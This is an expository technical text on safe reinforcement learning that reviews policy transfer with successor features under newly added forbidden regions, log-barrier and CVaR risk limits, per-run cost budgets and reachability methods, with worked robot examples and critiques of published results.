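Training with a barrier prepares a policy for one region and one tolerance. If the wet patch dries and someone sets up a ladder on the other side of the room, a policy trained for the patch may drive the robot into the ladder. Retraining takes time, and the operator may not want the robot to learn by trial and error around a ladder. The alternative is to keep a library of source policies, trained earlier for other tasks, and let the robot choose among them, taking the new region into account.

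Chehade and colleagues published such a method in 2024 as caution-aware transfer (CAT). Later versions of the paper call it test-time risk adaptation via mixture of agents (TRAM). The latest version, from November 2026, adds a comparison with an agent trained for the new region and a test with a logarithmic penalty.

### Successor features

The robot has to work out quickly how much each source policy would earn on the new task. Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, showed how to do this when only the reward changes. They write the reward as

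r(s, a, s′) = φ(s, a, s′) · w,

where φ is a list of features of a single step and w is a list of weights. The dot means that we multiply matching entries and add up the results. The features are the same for every task, and the weights define the task. For the robot, φ might contain its progress towards the charger, its progress towards a shelf and the energy it used. The weights (1, 0, −0.1) then reward it for reaching the charger cheaply, and (0, 1, −0.1) for reaching the shelf cheaply.

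The *successor features* ψ(s, a) of a policy are the expected discounted totals of these features if the agent takes action a in state s and then follows the policy. Because the reward is linear in the features, the expected return from that point is

Q(s, a) = ψ(s, a) · w.

If ψ is (5, 2, 10), for example, the action is worth 4 on the charger task and 1 on the shelf task. Successor features satisfy a Bellman equation in which φ takes the place of the reward, so standard algorithms can learn them. Evaluating an old policy on a new task then takes one multiplication per feature.

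If one feature is 1 inside U and 0 outside, its entry in ψ is the expected discounted number of future steps in U. But designers choose the features before training, so a region that appears later has no feature. Successor features therefore give the return on the new task, but exposure to the new region has to be computed another way.

### Choosing again at every step

Barreto and colleagues combine several source policies by choosing, in each state, the action with the highest value under any of them. They call this *generalised policy improvement*. If the values are exact, the combined policy earns at least as much as every source policy from every state.

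To see why, suppose the robot takes the highest-valued action and then, for the rest of the run, follows the source policy that gave the action that value. Its expected return is at least that of the best source from that state. Choosing again in each later state cannot lower the expected return. The combined policy can be strictly better than all its sources, because one may be good at leaving the door and another at approaching the charger.

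Errors in the values weaken the guarantee. If every value is within e of the truth, the combined policy's return may fall short of the best source policy's by up to 2e/(1 − γ). At γ = 0.99, an error of 0.01 allows a shortfall of up to 2.

### One penalty for each source

TRAM adds a risk term to this rule. With the log barrier, it works as follows:

1. For each source j, estimate the exposure dⱼ(U) to the new region and compute the penalty ρⱼ = −log(δ − dⱼ(U)).
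2. In the current state s, compute Qⱼ(s, a) for every source and every action.
3. Subtract cρⱼ from each of the values of source j.
4. Take the action with the highest score.
5. In the next state, repeat from step 2 with the same penalties.

An optional screen removes any source whose risk exceeds a set threshold. The networks stay fixed, so the robot can start as soon as it has the penalties.

Suppose the library consists of the short route, with a return of 10 and an exposure of 0.10, and the long dry route, with a return of 6. At a tolerance of 0.05 the short route has an infinite penalty, so the robot always takes the long one. The best policy within the limit mixes the two and has a return of 8, but the rule cannot produce it because it never randomises between sources. If every source exceeded the tolerance, all the scores would be minus infinity and the rule could not select one.

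Each ρⱼ is a single number that applies in every state. A source that crosses the wet patch near the door keeps its full penalty at the far end of the room, where its actions are harmless. Another source may have a low penalty because it never comes near the patch when it starts from the door, even though it would drive across it from somewhere else.

The penalty is also the same for every action of a given source. If all sources have the same penalty, c has no effect. With a very large c, the robot uses only the values of the source with the lowest penalty and takes the action with the highest value on the new task. That action may differ from what the source would do, and can lead into U.

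### What the guarantee covers

Switching under TRAM's rule can lower the return, but only by a bounded amount. The robot switches from source j to source k only if k's score is at least as high, so the switch lowers its expected return by at most c(ρⱼ − ρₖ). Over a whole run, these losses add up to at most c times the difference between ρⱼ and the lowest penalty in the library, so the combined policy's return is within that amount of source j's, provided the values are exact.

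Chehade and colleagues bound how far the combined policy falls short of the policy that earns the most on the new task. The bounds depend on the *reward mismatch*, which measures how much the new reward differs from the one a source was trained on. They also depend on L, the most that the penalty can change per unit of change in the occupancy, measured as the sum of absolute differences. The combined policy's return falls short by at most the mismatch of the best-matched source plus 2Lc. Its return minus c times its own penalty falls short by at most that mismatch plus 4Lc.

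For the log barrier, L is at most 1/(2ε) if the slack never drops below ε, because the exposure changes by at most half of the summed difference. An earlier version of the paper listed the barrier among the risks with a finite L without stating this condition. With δ = 0.05 and a slack of at least 0.01, L can be 50. At c = 0.4, the term 4Lc is then 80, far more than the returns of 10 and 6 from the two routes. Bounding the penalty difference directly gives a much tighter limit on the lost return. Slacks between 0.01 and 0.05 give penalties that differ by at most log 5, or about 1.6, so switching loses at most about 0.64.

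Neither bound limits the exposure. The comparison policy ignores risk and may pass through the forbidden region in every run, so a return close to its return is not evidence of safety. If the comparison policy's exposure exceeds δ, its barrier penalty is infinite, and the bound that includes the penalties holds for any policy. This bound also assumes that the combined policy has a slack of at least ε, which is already more than the limit requires.

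### Two dry routes that make a wet one

The combined policy can enter U even if no source ever does. Suppose one source drives from the door to a shelf in the north-east corner, and another drives straight from wherever it is to a charger in the south-east corner. The wet patch lies between the shelf and the charger. Both routes from the door are dry, so both sources have an exposure of 0 and a penalty of 3.0.

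The new task rewards the robot for reaching the shelf and then the charger, with a larger reward for the shelf. At the door, the first source has the higher score. Once the robot is at the shelf, following the first source earns no more reward, so the robot switches to the second and drives straight across the patch. If it is inside the patch from step 40 to step 49, the exposure at γ = 0.99 is 0.064, above the tolerance of 0.05.

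Chehade and colleagues measure this effect with the *stitching mismatch*. They average the sources' occupancies, weighting each by the share of discounted time for which the robot uses that source. The mismatch m is the sum of absolute differences between this average and the combined policy's true occupancy. For a convex risk, the combined policy's penalty exceeds the weighted average of the sources' penalties by at most Lm. With the barrier, this bound again requires a finite L at the combined policy.

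The same reasoning also bounds exposure, without needing that condition. If the absolute differences between two occupancies add up to m, the occupancies differ by at most m/2 on any region. The combined exposure is therefore at most the weighted average of the sources' exposures plus m/2. In the shelf example, m must be at least 0.128. But estimating m requires running the combined policy, and then we can count its steps in U directly. The mismatch is more useful as a warning that the library represents the combined behaviour poorly, which may matter for the next region too.

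### Grid worlds and a robot arm

In grid worlds with δ = 0.5, TRAM with the barrier avoided the danger zones, while plain successor features and a variance-based method did not. When Chehade and colleagues removed the risk, TRAM took the high-reward path again, but the variance-based method stayed cautious. These tests show that the rule responds to a region specified after training, but the tolerance is very loose. The barrier's slope rises only from 2 at zero exposure to 2.5 at an exposure of 0.1, so a linear penalty would have had nearly the same effect.

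The first larger test used Reacher, a simulated two-jointed arm that has to bring its tip to a target. Chehade and colleagues trained four source policies on different targets, without a risk term. They then set a new target, added a forbidden region and counted a failure whenever the tip entered it. Over 100 tests, failures fell from 85 per cent with plain switching to 26 per cent with TRAM at c = 5, a difference far too large to be chance, but the tip ended slightly farther from the target.

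Although the arm moves continuously, its controller could give each joint only its minimum torque, zero or its maximum. The two joints therefore had nine combinations, and the rule compared 36 scores at each step. Seven joints with three levels each would have 2,187 combinations. For continuous torques, one could score only the action that each source proposes. If the sources are deterministic, the bound on lost return still holds, because its proof requires only that those actions be available.

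### A circle drawn after training

In Safety-Gymnasium, the robot had to reach a goal at (0.7, 0.7). After training, Chehade and colleagues placed a forbidden circle of radius 0.18 around (0.245, 0.245), on the straight line from the middle of the floor to the goal. In 1,000 runs of up to 1,000 steps each, the hit probability was 0.502 without a risk term and 0.209 with TRAM. The variance-based method was only modestly better than using no risk term. A frozen safety estimate that could not fully adjust to the new circle came close to TRAM on exposure in the worst runs, but had more hits.

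This is good evidence that scoring the requested risk works better than scoring a different one. A hit probability of 0.209 is still high for a region the robot is supposed to avoid, and a separate set of tests showed that making it much lower could mean completing far fewer tasks.

Chehade and colleagues also used the rule to combine two language models, penalising each for departing from a safe reference model. GPT-4, as judge, preferred TRAM's answers overall to answers chosen only for their reward score. The test has no forbidden region, and they do not present it as evidence about occupancy.

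### Against an agent trained for the new region

The separate tests moved the goal to (0.5, 0.5), kept the same circle and used a library of 39 sources, none of them trained for that goal. Here, the penalty for each source was c times its hit probability. The baseline was a version of PPO with an adaptive multiplier, trained on the new goal and circle for 750,000 steps with a target hit probability of 0.10. The PPO row comes from one training run, and each TRAM row is an average over three sets of 300 test runs.

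| Method | Reached the goal | Hit probability |
|---|---|---|
| Constrained PPO | 99.7% | 0.240 |
| TRAM, c = 64,000 | 63.0% | 0.360 |
| TRAM, c = 128,000 | 36.6% | 0.290 |
| TRAM, c = 1,000,000 | 10.2% | 0.086 |

PPO missed its target by a wide margin. Only TRAM with the largest c brought the hit probability below 0.10, and it did so by failing at the task in nine runs out of ten. A robot that used the PPO policy in 36 per cent of runs and otherwise stood still outside the circle would have the same hit probability, 0.086, and would reach the goal in about 36 per cent of runs. At the two smaller values of c, PPO was better than TRAM on both measures.

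PPO had the advantage of training on the new task, which took about 40 minutes. TRAM needs no training at that stage, but in these tests every source policy has to run again for each new circle. With 100 runs per source, that takes about an hour in sequence, or a minute and a half if all the sources run in parallel. So TRAM saves time over PPO only if the sources run in parallel or their occupancies are already stored. Once the penalties are computed, choosing an action from a library of 20 sources takes 2.65 milliseconds.

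### Why c was five in one task and a million in another

The rule subtracts cρⱼ from an action value, so c only matters if the penalty is large enough to change which value is highest. Suppose one source has an action value of 60,000 and a hit probability of 0.5, and another has a value of 50,000 and a probability of 0.1. The robot switches to the second only if c is above 10,000/0.4, or 25,000. If both action values were a thousand times smaller, c would only have to be above 25. In the Safety-Gymnasium library, where action values were as high as 100,000, the useful values of c were between about 10,000 and 1,000,000.

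Those action values are puzzling because whole runs in the same tests earned returns of about 0.2 to 2.3. Unless the source networks use a reward on a very different scale, they greatly overestimate the values, and the bound on lost return means little because it depends on accurate values.

A larger c didn't always make the robot safer either. When Chehade and colleagues repeated the test with five circle sizes, raising c from 128,000 to 256,000 increased the hit probability at four sizes and lowered the success rate at all five. For the largest circle, the hit probability rose from 0.450 to 0.553, about 2.5 standard errors. If we solved the penalised problem exactly, more weight on risk could never increase the risk. Chehade and colleagues attribute the exceptions to chance and to switching between sources with similar risks. Switching seems the more important cause, since the combined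 policy can enter the circle more often than the sources it uses. A designer therefore has to test the combined policy at each value of c.

### A logarithm with a tolerance of one

For the log-barrier test, Chehade and colleagues replaced each source's hit probability p with −log(1 − p), using a circle of radius 0.09. This is the barrier with δ = 1, applied to the hit probability instead of the exposure. The table compares this penalty with p and with a barrier at a tolerance of 0.25. It subtracts each penalty's value at p = 0, which doesn't affect the choice of source.

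| Hit probability p | Linear penalty | Log barrier, δ = 1 | Log barrier, δ = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.22 |
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.51 |
| 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.22 | 1.61 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.69 | infinite |
| 0.9 | 0.90 | 2.30 | infinite |

For source policies that rarely enter the circle, the tested barrier is almost a linear penalty. It differs much from a linear penalty only for sources that enter in more than half of their runs. The test provides little evidence about a tight tolerance, where the barrier's steep rise would matter and few sources might remain.

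The results for the logarithmic penalty also resemble those for the linear one. With the same circle and library, the linear penalty reached the goal in 74.0 per cent of runs at a hit probability of 0.303, and in 60.7 per cent at 0.173. The logarithmic penalty did slightly better, with 81.4 per cent at 0.289 and 72.0 per cent at 0.216, but each linear result comes from a single set of 300 runs.

The test is more informative about switching, because Chehade and colleagues compared the full rule with a simpler one that picks a single source policy for the whole run, based on its return minus c times its penalty.

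| Rule | c | Reached the goal | Hit probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| One source per run | 0 | 100% | 0.907 |
| One source per run | 1.0 | 62.7% | 0.497 |
| One source per run | 1.5 | 46.0% | 0.293 |
| One source per run | 2.0 | 13.0% | 0.033 |
| New choice at each step | 10,000 | 87.9% | 0.411 |
| New choice at each step | 12,000 | 81.4% | 0.289 |
| New choice at each step | 16,000 | 72.0% | 0.216 |

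At c = 16,000, switching reached the goal in 72 per cent of runs with a hit probability of 0.22. The closest single source reached it in 46 per cent of runs with a hit probability of 0.29. A stricter comparison lets the robot pick between the single sources at random before each run. The best such mixture with a hit probability of 0.216 reaches the goal in about 36 per cent of runs, half as often as switching. Switching can create new risks, as in the shelf example, but here it clearly produced better behaviour than any single source.

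In the runs with a low c, the most frequently chosen source still supplied about 81 per cent of the steps, and two others supplied about 14 and 5 per cent.

### Penalising variance instead

The variance-based method in these comparisons comes from Gimelfarb, Barreto and colleagues (2021), in *Risk-Aware Transfer in Reinforcement Learning using Successor Features*. They replace the expected return with the *entropic utility*,

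(1/β) log E[e^(βR)],

where R is the return of a run and a negative β makes the agent cautious. For small β, this is roughly the expected return plus β/2 times the variance of the return. To estimate it, they store the covariance matrix Σ(s, a) of the feature totals along with ψ(s, a). The variance on a new task is then w · Σw, so the agent can change both the task and its level of caution with simple arithmetic.

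The entropic utility satisfies its own Bellman equation, and the argument for switching carries over. If the utilities are exact, the combined policy's utility from every state is at least that of every source policy. The log barrier has no such equation, so TRAM uses one constant per source policy and loses that guarantee.

Training source policies with a cautious objective is not enough to make their combination safe, as Gimelfarb and colleagues show in a small grid example. The grid had two types of trap, and entering either ended the run with a penalty fixed for each task. They trained two source policies with the cautious objective, one with a penalty of 20 for both types and the other with no penalty for either. In the new task, only the first type had a penalty. When they combined the policies by evaluating them with entropic utility, the agent found a fairly safe route that used parts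 of both. When they used expected return instead, the agent did not find such a route.

In a larger grid with 128 tasks in sequence, the cautious agent earned less than the risk-neutral agent, but its failures gradually declined while the risk-neutral agent's rose slightly. On the two-joint arm, with four training targets and eight new ones, the cautious agent failed considerably less often and learned to hover near a target just outside the risky area. In both experiments, the danger took the form of random penalties, which raised the variance. A forbidden region adds nothing to the variance if the reward doesn't change there, which explains the method's weak result in the tests by Chehade and colleagues.

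Chehade and colleagues also argue that source policies should be trained without any risk term, because caution about one risk may remove behaviour that would be useful under another. They prove that such a library is the best choice when the future risk is unknown, but the proof assumes that risk-averse training can only shrink the set of behaviours that mixtures of the sources can produce. This assumption fails in the two-route example, where training for return alone produces only the short route and adding a penalty for wet floors produces the long one. A library trained under several different penalties would contain both, so the long route would still be available when the short one becomes forbidden.

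### Charging for the risk from here on

A state-dependent penalty would remove the oddities of a constant one. In *Safety-Constrained Policy Transfer with Successor Features*, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2022) score each action by its expected return plus λ times its expected discounted time in safe states, both from the current state onwards. This is equivalent to subtracting a penalty for future steps in U. In the shelf example, driving straight to the charger would score lower once the robot was at the shelf, because the penalty would include the patch ahead.

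The algorithm estimates λ from the library alone. Starting with λ at zero, it repeatedly picks the source with the highest penalised return, then raises λ if that source exceeds the limit and lowers λ if it stays below. The steps shrink over time, and λ converges. In the two-route example, λ would settle at 40, where both routes score the same, so the method has the same weakness as any fixed multiplier. Its guarantee also concerns the penalised return, which can be high even for a policy that exceeds the limit.

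In a grid world and two robot simulations, Feng and colleagues' agent visited unsafe states less often than the alternatives. Chehade and colleagues included a one-step variant of this method in the Safety-Gymnasium test, and its agent largely stopped doing the task. That result is only weak evidence about the full algorithm.

Feng and colleagues' method needs a cost that is linear in the features, so regions that appear after training are again a problem. The newer behaviour foundation models used in *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2026) may avoid this problem. They learn a *successor measure* for a wide range of policies, which gives the expected discounted number of future visits to any set of states from each state and action. Once someone draws U, the robot could look up each source's future exposure from its current position, without new runs.

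A barrier could then set the size of the penalty. For each action, the rule would subtract c/(δ − d(U)) times the exposure that the action leads to, where d(U) is the measured exposure of the combined policy. While the penalty stays fixed, it acts as an ordinary reward, and the original argument for switching applies to return and penalty together. The robot would still have to run the combined policy to measure δ − d(U), and errors in the learned measure would matter most at the edge of U. Neither Chehade and colleagues nor Feng and colleagues tested this combination.

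## Limits that hold in every run

Exposure is an average over runs, so a policy can meet its tolerance and still exceed it in many single runs. In the two-route example, the best policy under a tolerance of 0.05 takes the short route in half of its runs. Those runs each have an exposure of 0.10, and the rest have none. The log barrier hardly changes this, since 40 per cent of runs still have an exposure of 0.10 at c = 0.4.

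Markov's inequality gives the worst case. If the average exposure is at most δ, at most a fraction δ/x of runs can have an exposure of x or more. With δ = 0.05, up to half of runs can reach an exposure of 0.10, and up to one in twenty can stay in the region from start to finish.

That may be acceptable for slow wear, which builds up over many runs, but not for damage that happens within one. Suppose the robot's motor fails after more than ten steps on wet floor in a single run. The robot has to cross one wet patch, which takes 3 steps in half of the runs and 8 in the other half, when the wheels slip. A shortcut across a second patch adds 5 wet steps and earns extra reward. We count steps without discounting.

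Crossing the first patch takes 5.5 steps on average, so a limit of 10 on the average number of wet steps lets the robot take the shortcut in 90 per cent of runs. If it takes the shortcut equally often after quick and slow first crossings, 45 per cent of runs end with 13 wet steps. The barrier cannot prevent this, because its penalty for a step in U does not depend on what happened earlier in the run. The table compares the limit on the average with two stricter ones.

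| The limit of 10 steps applies to | Runs with the shortcut | Runs over 10 steps |
|---|---|---|
| The average over all runs | 90% | 45% |
| The average over the worst fifth of runs | 58% | 8% |
| Every run | 50% | 0% |

### Averaging over the worst runs

Let D be the exposure of a single run, the discounted share of that run's time spent in U, so that d(U) is the average of D. The *conditional value at risk* at level α, or CVaR, is the average of D over the worst share α of runs:

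CVaR(D) = min over x of [ x + E[max(D − x, 0)]/α ].

At α = 1 it equals d(U), and as α shrinks to zero it approaches the exposure of the worst run.

CVaR can never exceed d(U)/α, so an ordinary tolerance of αδ keeps it at or below δ. This is often much stricter than necessary. With α = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the tolerance is 0.005, which rules out a policy with an exposure of 0.04 in every run, even though that policy's CVaR of 0.04 is within the limit. CVaR also depends on how much exposure varies between runs, which the occupancy measure does not determine, so methods that solve directly for the occupancy cannot handle CVaR limits.

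*WCSAC* (Yang, Simão and colleagues, 2021) adds a CVaR limit to SAC. Two networks predict the mean and the variance of the future cost from each state and action. If the cost is normally distributed, its CVaR is the mean plus a fixed number of standard deviations, about 0.8 at α = 0.5 and 1.75 at α = 0.1. A multiplier on this CVaR rises when the CVaR exceeds the limit and falls when the CVaR is below it.

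The method was tested in Safety Gym on a robot that had to reach a fixed goal past fixed hazards, with runs of up to 1,000 steps and a cost limit of 15. The table gives results from 300 test runs, 100 for each of three seeds.

| Algorithm | Average cost | Average cost, worst 10% of runs | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC, no limit | 21.7 | 56.5 | 0.97 |
| CPO | 16.3 | 58.3 | 0.84 |
| SAC-Lag | 14.3 | 141.8 | 0.27 |
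| WCSAC, α = 0.9 | 4.2 | 31.4 | 0.56 |
| WCSAC, α = 0.5 | 1.8 | 17.9 | 0.19 |
| WCSAC, α = 0.1 | 1.4 | 14.3 | −0.43 |

SAC-Lag met the average limit, but almost all of its cost came from the worst tenth of runs, and the other runs hardly touched a hazard. Only WCSAC at α = 0.1 kept the cost of its worst tenth of runs below 15, and it had the lowest return of the six. WCSAC at α = 0.9 is almost risk-neutral, yet it had a lower cost and a higher return than SAC-Lag, so some of WCSAC's advantage must come from something other than the tail limit.

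The normal distribution is a poor fit for costs like these. If one run in ten costs 143 and the rest cost nothing, the normal formula gives a CVaR of about 90 at α = 0.1, but the true value is 143. The formula therefore underestimates CVaR when violations are rare and severe, which is when a tail limit matters most.

Lee and colleagues limit a CVaR taken over discounted steps instead of whole runs. Their algorithm changes the reward, trains a standard algorithm such as PPO on it, and then adjusts the threshold x and the multipliers. They report fewer violations of the risk limits on standard benchmarks. If the cost measures how deep the robot is in a hazard, their limit puts extra weight on the deepest steps. If the cost is only 0 or 1, the average over the worst share α of steps is d(U)/α, up to a maximum of 1. The limit is then an ordinary exposure limit on another scale, so wet steps spread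 evenly over runs count the same as an equal number packed into a few runs.

### Carrying the unused budget in the state

To keep every run within a limit, the robot needs to know how much of the limit it has already used. We can add one number to the state, the remaining budget z. It starts at b and changes after each step according to

z ← (z − cost)/γ.

Dividing by γ keeps the budget z in units of the current step, since discounting makes later costs count for less. Costs are never negative, so once z falls below zero it stays there, and its sign at the end shows whether the run broke its limit.

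With discounting, the budget grows while the robot waits. At γ = 0.99, a tolerance of 0.05 gives b = 5. The ten-step crossing that starts at step 20 uses 7.8, which breaks the limit. If the robot waits by the door until step 65, its budget grows to 9.6, just enough for the crossing. Counting costs without discounting is therefore better for a limit on each run, and the budget update is then plain subtraction.

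Sauté RL, the method that brought this extra state into reinforcement learning, replaces the reward with a large penalty whenever z is negative. A standard algorithm can then train a policy that takes both s and z as input. In the example with two patches, the robot has 7 allowed steps left after a quick first crossing, so it takes the shortcut. After a slow crossing it has 2 left, so it goes round. The same policy can therefore become cautious partway through a run, which a barrier on the average cannot make it do. The penalty must exceed whatever the robot could gain by going over the limit, so a finite penalty does not guarantee the limit in every task.

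*Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration* (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues, 2022) introduces Simmer, which adds a schedule for the budget during training. Agents trained with a small budget had smaller bursts of cost, so Simmer starts with a strict budget and gradually raises it to the target. One version uses a controller that raises the budget when recent costs are low and lowers it when they are high. The other learns by trial and error whether to raise, lower or keep it. In the paper's experiments, the schedules improved safety during training.

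They also recommend the extra state for limits on the average cost, but the theoretical case for it is weaker there. When reward and cost share one discount factor and runs have no fixed end, a memoryless policy can match the average return and cost of any policy with memory, so any gain must come from easier training.

### How much budget each action needs

Castellano, Min and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints*, require that, with probability one, a run suffers at most Δ units of damage. They use a one-state example to show why a policy needs memory to earn the most reward within this limit. Going left earns a reward, causes one unit of damage and returns to the same state, while going right ends the run. The best policy goes left Δ times and then right. Without memory, the only policy that stays within the limit always goes right, which earns the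 least.

A limit of Δ on average damage would allow a memoryless policy to go left with probability Δ/(Δ + 1). With Δ = 5, that policy incurs five units of damage on average and more than five in about a third of its runs.

Their method computes the smallest budget k(s, a) that makes an action certain to stay within the limit, provided the agent acts as carefully as possible afterwards:

k(s, a) = max over possible next states s′ of [ damage + min over a′ of k(s′, a′) ],

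where damage is 1 if the step to s′ can cause damage and 0 otherwise. Starting from zero everywhere and applying the equation repeatedly gives the right values. The agent may then take an action only if its remaining budget is at least k(s, a). In the two-patch example the shortcut needs 5, so it is unavailable after a slow first crossing. Reward plays no part in k, and an ordinary algorithm can look for the best return among the actions that remain.

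The maximum covers every possible next state, however unlikely. With the normally distributed steering error of the earlier example, there is always some chance that the robot lands in U, however far away it drives. The required budget over an unlimited run is therefore infinite everywhere, and no policy qualifies. A limit that holds with probability one makes sense only if we can bound the disturbances. When we estimate the possible transitions from data, we also treat any slip missing from the data as impossible.

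*Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan and Zhu, 2024) requires the running total cost to stay within budget at every moment and allows costs of any size. The limit at every moment matters when costs can be negative, as when a car refuels. Total time spent in U never falls, so a limit on the final total is the same as a limit throughout the run.

Methods that enforce a cost limit in every run add the total cost so far to the state and remove every action that could immediately exceed the budget. The result is an ordinary decision problem with a deterministic best policy. It is hard to solve in general because the knapsack problem is a special case. In that case there is one state, and at each step the agent takes or skips an item. The reward is the item's value and the cost is its weight, so the best policy packs the most valuable knapsack that the budget allows. With two separate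 limits, even finding a policy that meets both is NP-hard.

These problems are not serious for a single forbidden region. The number of steps inside U is a whole number, so a budget of 25 multiplies the number of states by 26. Three regions with a budget of 25 each would multiply it by 17,576. McMahan and Zhu also prove that a policy optimised for an average limit can exceed a per-run limit by any amount. Lowering the average limit until every run complies can reduce the return by any amount.

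### Budgets when the outcome is random

Brahmanage and Kumar (2026), in *Beyond Hard Constraints*, train a policy with a cost budget from recorded data alone. They first learn the lowest expected future cost that any policy could achieve after each action. They then train for reward, using only actions whose lowest expected cost fits within the current budget. During training they pair each recorded step with random budgets, so one policy works for many budgets.

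Subtracting the actual costs from the budget works in a deterministic environment, but in a stochastic one the robot can run out of permitted actions. Suppose the budget is 7 and an action leads, with equal probability, to a state where the lowest expected future cost is 3 or to one where it is 9. The average is 6, so the action is allowed, but if the robot reaches the second state, it has a budget of 7 and needs 9. Brahmanage and Kumar therefore reset the budget to the lowest expected cost at the new state plus the difference between the old budget and the average, which here is 1. The new budget is 4 in the first state and 10 in the second.

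This rule always leaves the robot a permitted action and keeps the average cost over runs within the original limit, but it doesn't guarantee that any single run stays within it. The budget now rises after bad luck, when a limit on each run would require more caution.

The method was tested on 38 benchmark tasks, using three seeds and three cost limits. It kept the average cost below the limit in all three groups of tasks, at 0.57, 0.67 and 0.81 times the limit. Of the four other methods tested, which also adapt to different budgets, only CAPS did the same. CAPS earned about as much reward as the new method in the first two groups and much less in the third, which consists of driving tasks. In one button-pressing task, the new method's average cost was 0.79 times the limit with a standard deviation of 2.10, so some results must be far above that average.

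They also trained a policy on recorded ship movements in the Singapore Strait. Its success rate was 88 per cent, against 73 per cent for CAPS. Its rate of coming too close to other vessels was 0.26, slightly below the human crews' 0.30. Two other methods came too close at lower rates, but their success rates were only 23 per cent and zero.

A safety filter can also base its decisions on the remaining budget. Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli (2025), in *ProSh*, add a risk budget to the state and filter the policy's actions. The simpler motorway-merging filter in *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* sets a threshold at each step by dividing the remaining budget by the number of steps left, and lowers it when traffic is dense or changing quickly. If the policy's action would use more of the budget than the threshold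 allows, the filter replaces it with the action that has the lowest predicted risk.

The rule keeps every run within its budget if the predicted costs are correct and there is always an action whose cost fits the remaining budget, because no step can then exceed what is left. The paper's proof also requires the thresholds to sum to no more than the budget, but this condition is unnecessary.

The rule suits a graded cost, such as closeness to other cars, but not a cost that is always either 0 or 1. With a budget of 25 and 1,000 steps, the threshold starts at 0.025, so the filter would block every step into U until about the last 25 steps and then permit them all.

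In four simulated driving tasks, each with four levels of changing traffic, the filter cut the average collision rate from 8.2 to 0.7 per cent. The reduction was smallest at intersections, from 4.5 to 0.7 per cent, and largest on a racetrack, from 8.6 to 0.3 per cent. The baseline was the same policy without a filter, so the comparison is good evidence for filtering but does not isolate the effect of the budget rule. The policy chose from a short list of actions, so these results are not about continuous control.

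### A barrier on the exposure of each run

We could also keep the logarithm but apply it to each run's exposure, so that the objective contains the average of −log(δ − D) instead of −log(δ − d(U)). This penalty is infinite if any run with positive probability reaches the tolerance. It is never lower than the ordinary barrier, because −log is convex. With a tolerance of 0.11, half of the runs at an exposure of 0.10 and the rest at zero, the ordinary barrier is 2.8 and the average of the per-run barriers is 3.4.

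*Risk-Aware General-Utility Markov Decision Processes* (Santos, Vital and colleagues, 2026) gives a general method for objectives of this type. The method adds to the state a table of the run's occupancy so far. Each visit to a state-action pair at step t adds γᵗ to that pair's entry, and the objective depends only on the finished table. The method minimises the entropic risk of the objective, which puts more weight on bad runs as a parameter β grows.

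The number of possible tables grows so fast with the length of the run that the agent does not use a policy trained in advance. At each step, the agent simulates many possible continuations, builds a search tree from them and picks the action with the lowest estimated risk.

In one test, an agent had to spread its time evenly over a 10 × 10 grid where it could get stuck on some squares. Increasing β, the weight on bad runs, from almost zero to a very large value raised the average cost over 128 runs from 0.167 to 0.30 and lowered the worst from 0.93 to 0.48. With the large β, the agent went to the corner of the grid that had no risky squares.

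For a forbidden region, the table reduces to one number, the discounted time in U so far, so the search would be much smaller. But the proof requires an objective that is bounded and changes at a limited rate, and the log barrier meets neither condition. Extending the barrier as a straight line below a small slack, as in earlier sections, would satisfy both, but a run over the limit would then have only a finite penalty.

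### Limiting the chance of failure

In a *reach-avoid* task, the robot has to reach a goal without entering U on the way. Ni and Kamgarpour (2024), in *A learning-based approach to stochastic optimal control under reach-avoid constraint*, require the robot to succeed with at least a given probability. They add a flag to the state that records whether the run is still safe, has already failed or has reached the goal. The probability of success is then the expected value of a simple cost at the end of the run, so the log barrier applies. The slack is the current probability of success minus the required one.

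The algorithm adjusts its step size in the same way as an earlier log-barrier method from the same researchers. Under similar assumptions, it converges to the best policy, and with high probability every policy it tries meets the requirement. It has to start from a policy that succeeds more often than required, so it cannot handle a required success probability of one.

A flag that records whether the robot has entered the unsafe region can make it less careful. In the paper's example, half of all runs enter that region at once, and the required probability of reaching the goal without entering it is 0.4. Later the robot chooses between the goal and a reward of 1 elsewhere. With the flag, the best policy always takes the reward in runs that have already failed and goes to the goal four times out of five in the others, for an expected reward of 0.6. Without the flag, the robot has to go to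 the goal four times out of five in every run, for an expected reward of 0.2. The paper gives this last figure as 0.1, which doesn't match its own probabilities.

A limit on the chance of failure no longer constrains the robot once a run has failed. If the robot enters a wet patch of floor, it could stay there for the rest of the run without raising its chance of failure. If later entries do more damage, the task needs a second limit on the time spent in the patch.

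### Regions the agent must never enter

A tolerance of zero leaves no slack, so the barrier is infinite or undefined for every policy. Learned budgets also tend to fail at or near zero. In *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a filter kept the average cost per run within most of the budgets tested and exceeded the budget mainly when it was close to zero.

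*Hamilton–Jacobi reachability* replaces the sum of costs with a minimum. Let g(s) be a safety margin, such as the distance to U, which is negative inside U. The safety value V(s) is the smallest margin the robot will have from now on if it acts as safely as possible. In a deterministic environment,

V(s) = min{ g(s), max over a of V(s′) }.

A single entry makes the minimum negative, and no number of safe steps can offset it.

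In the earlier braking example, the robot is 0.2 m from the edge but needs 0.5 m to stop. Its margin is 0.2, but V is −0.3 because the robot will stop 0.3 m inside the forbidden region. The states with V of zero or more are those from which the robot can stay out for good. To allow for disturbances, we assume an opponent who always picks the worst one within a known bound.

Most earlier methods compute V first and use it to filter the actions of a policy trained only for reward. Rao, Jayanth and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, learn V and the policy together. One critic estimates the safety value of the current policy, and a second estimates its future reward, capped at the safety value. An action that leads out of the safe set then has a negative value, however much reward it would earn. Rao and colleagues multiply the margin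 by a large constant so that the cap does not distort choices between safe actions.

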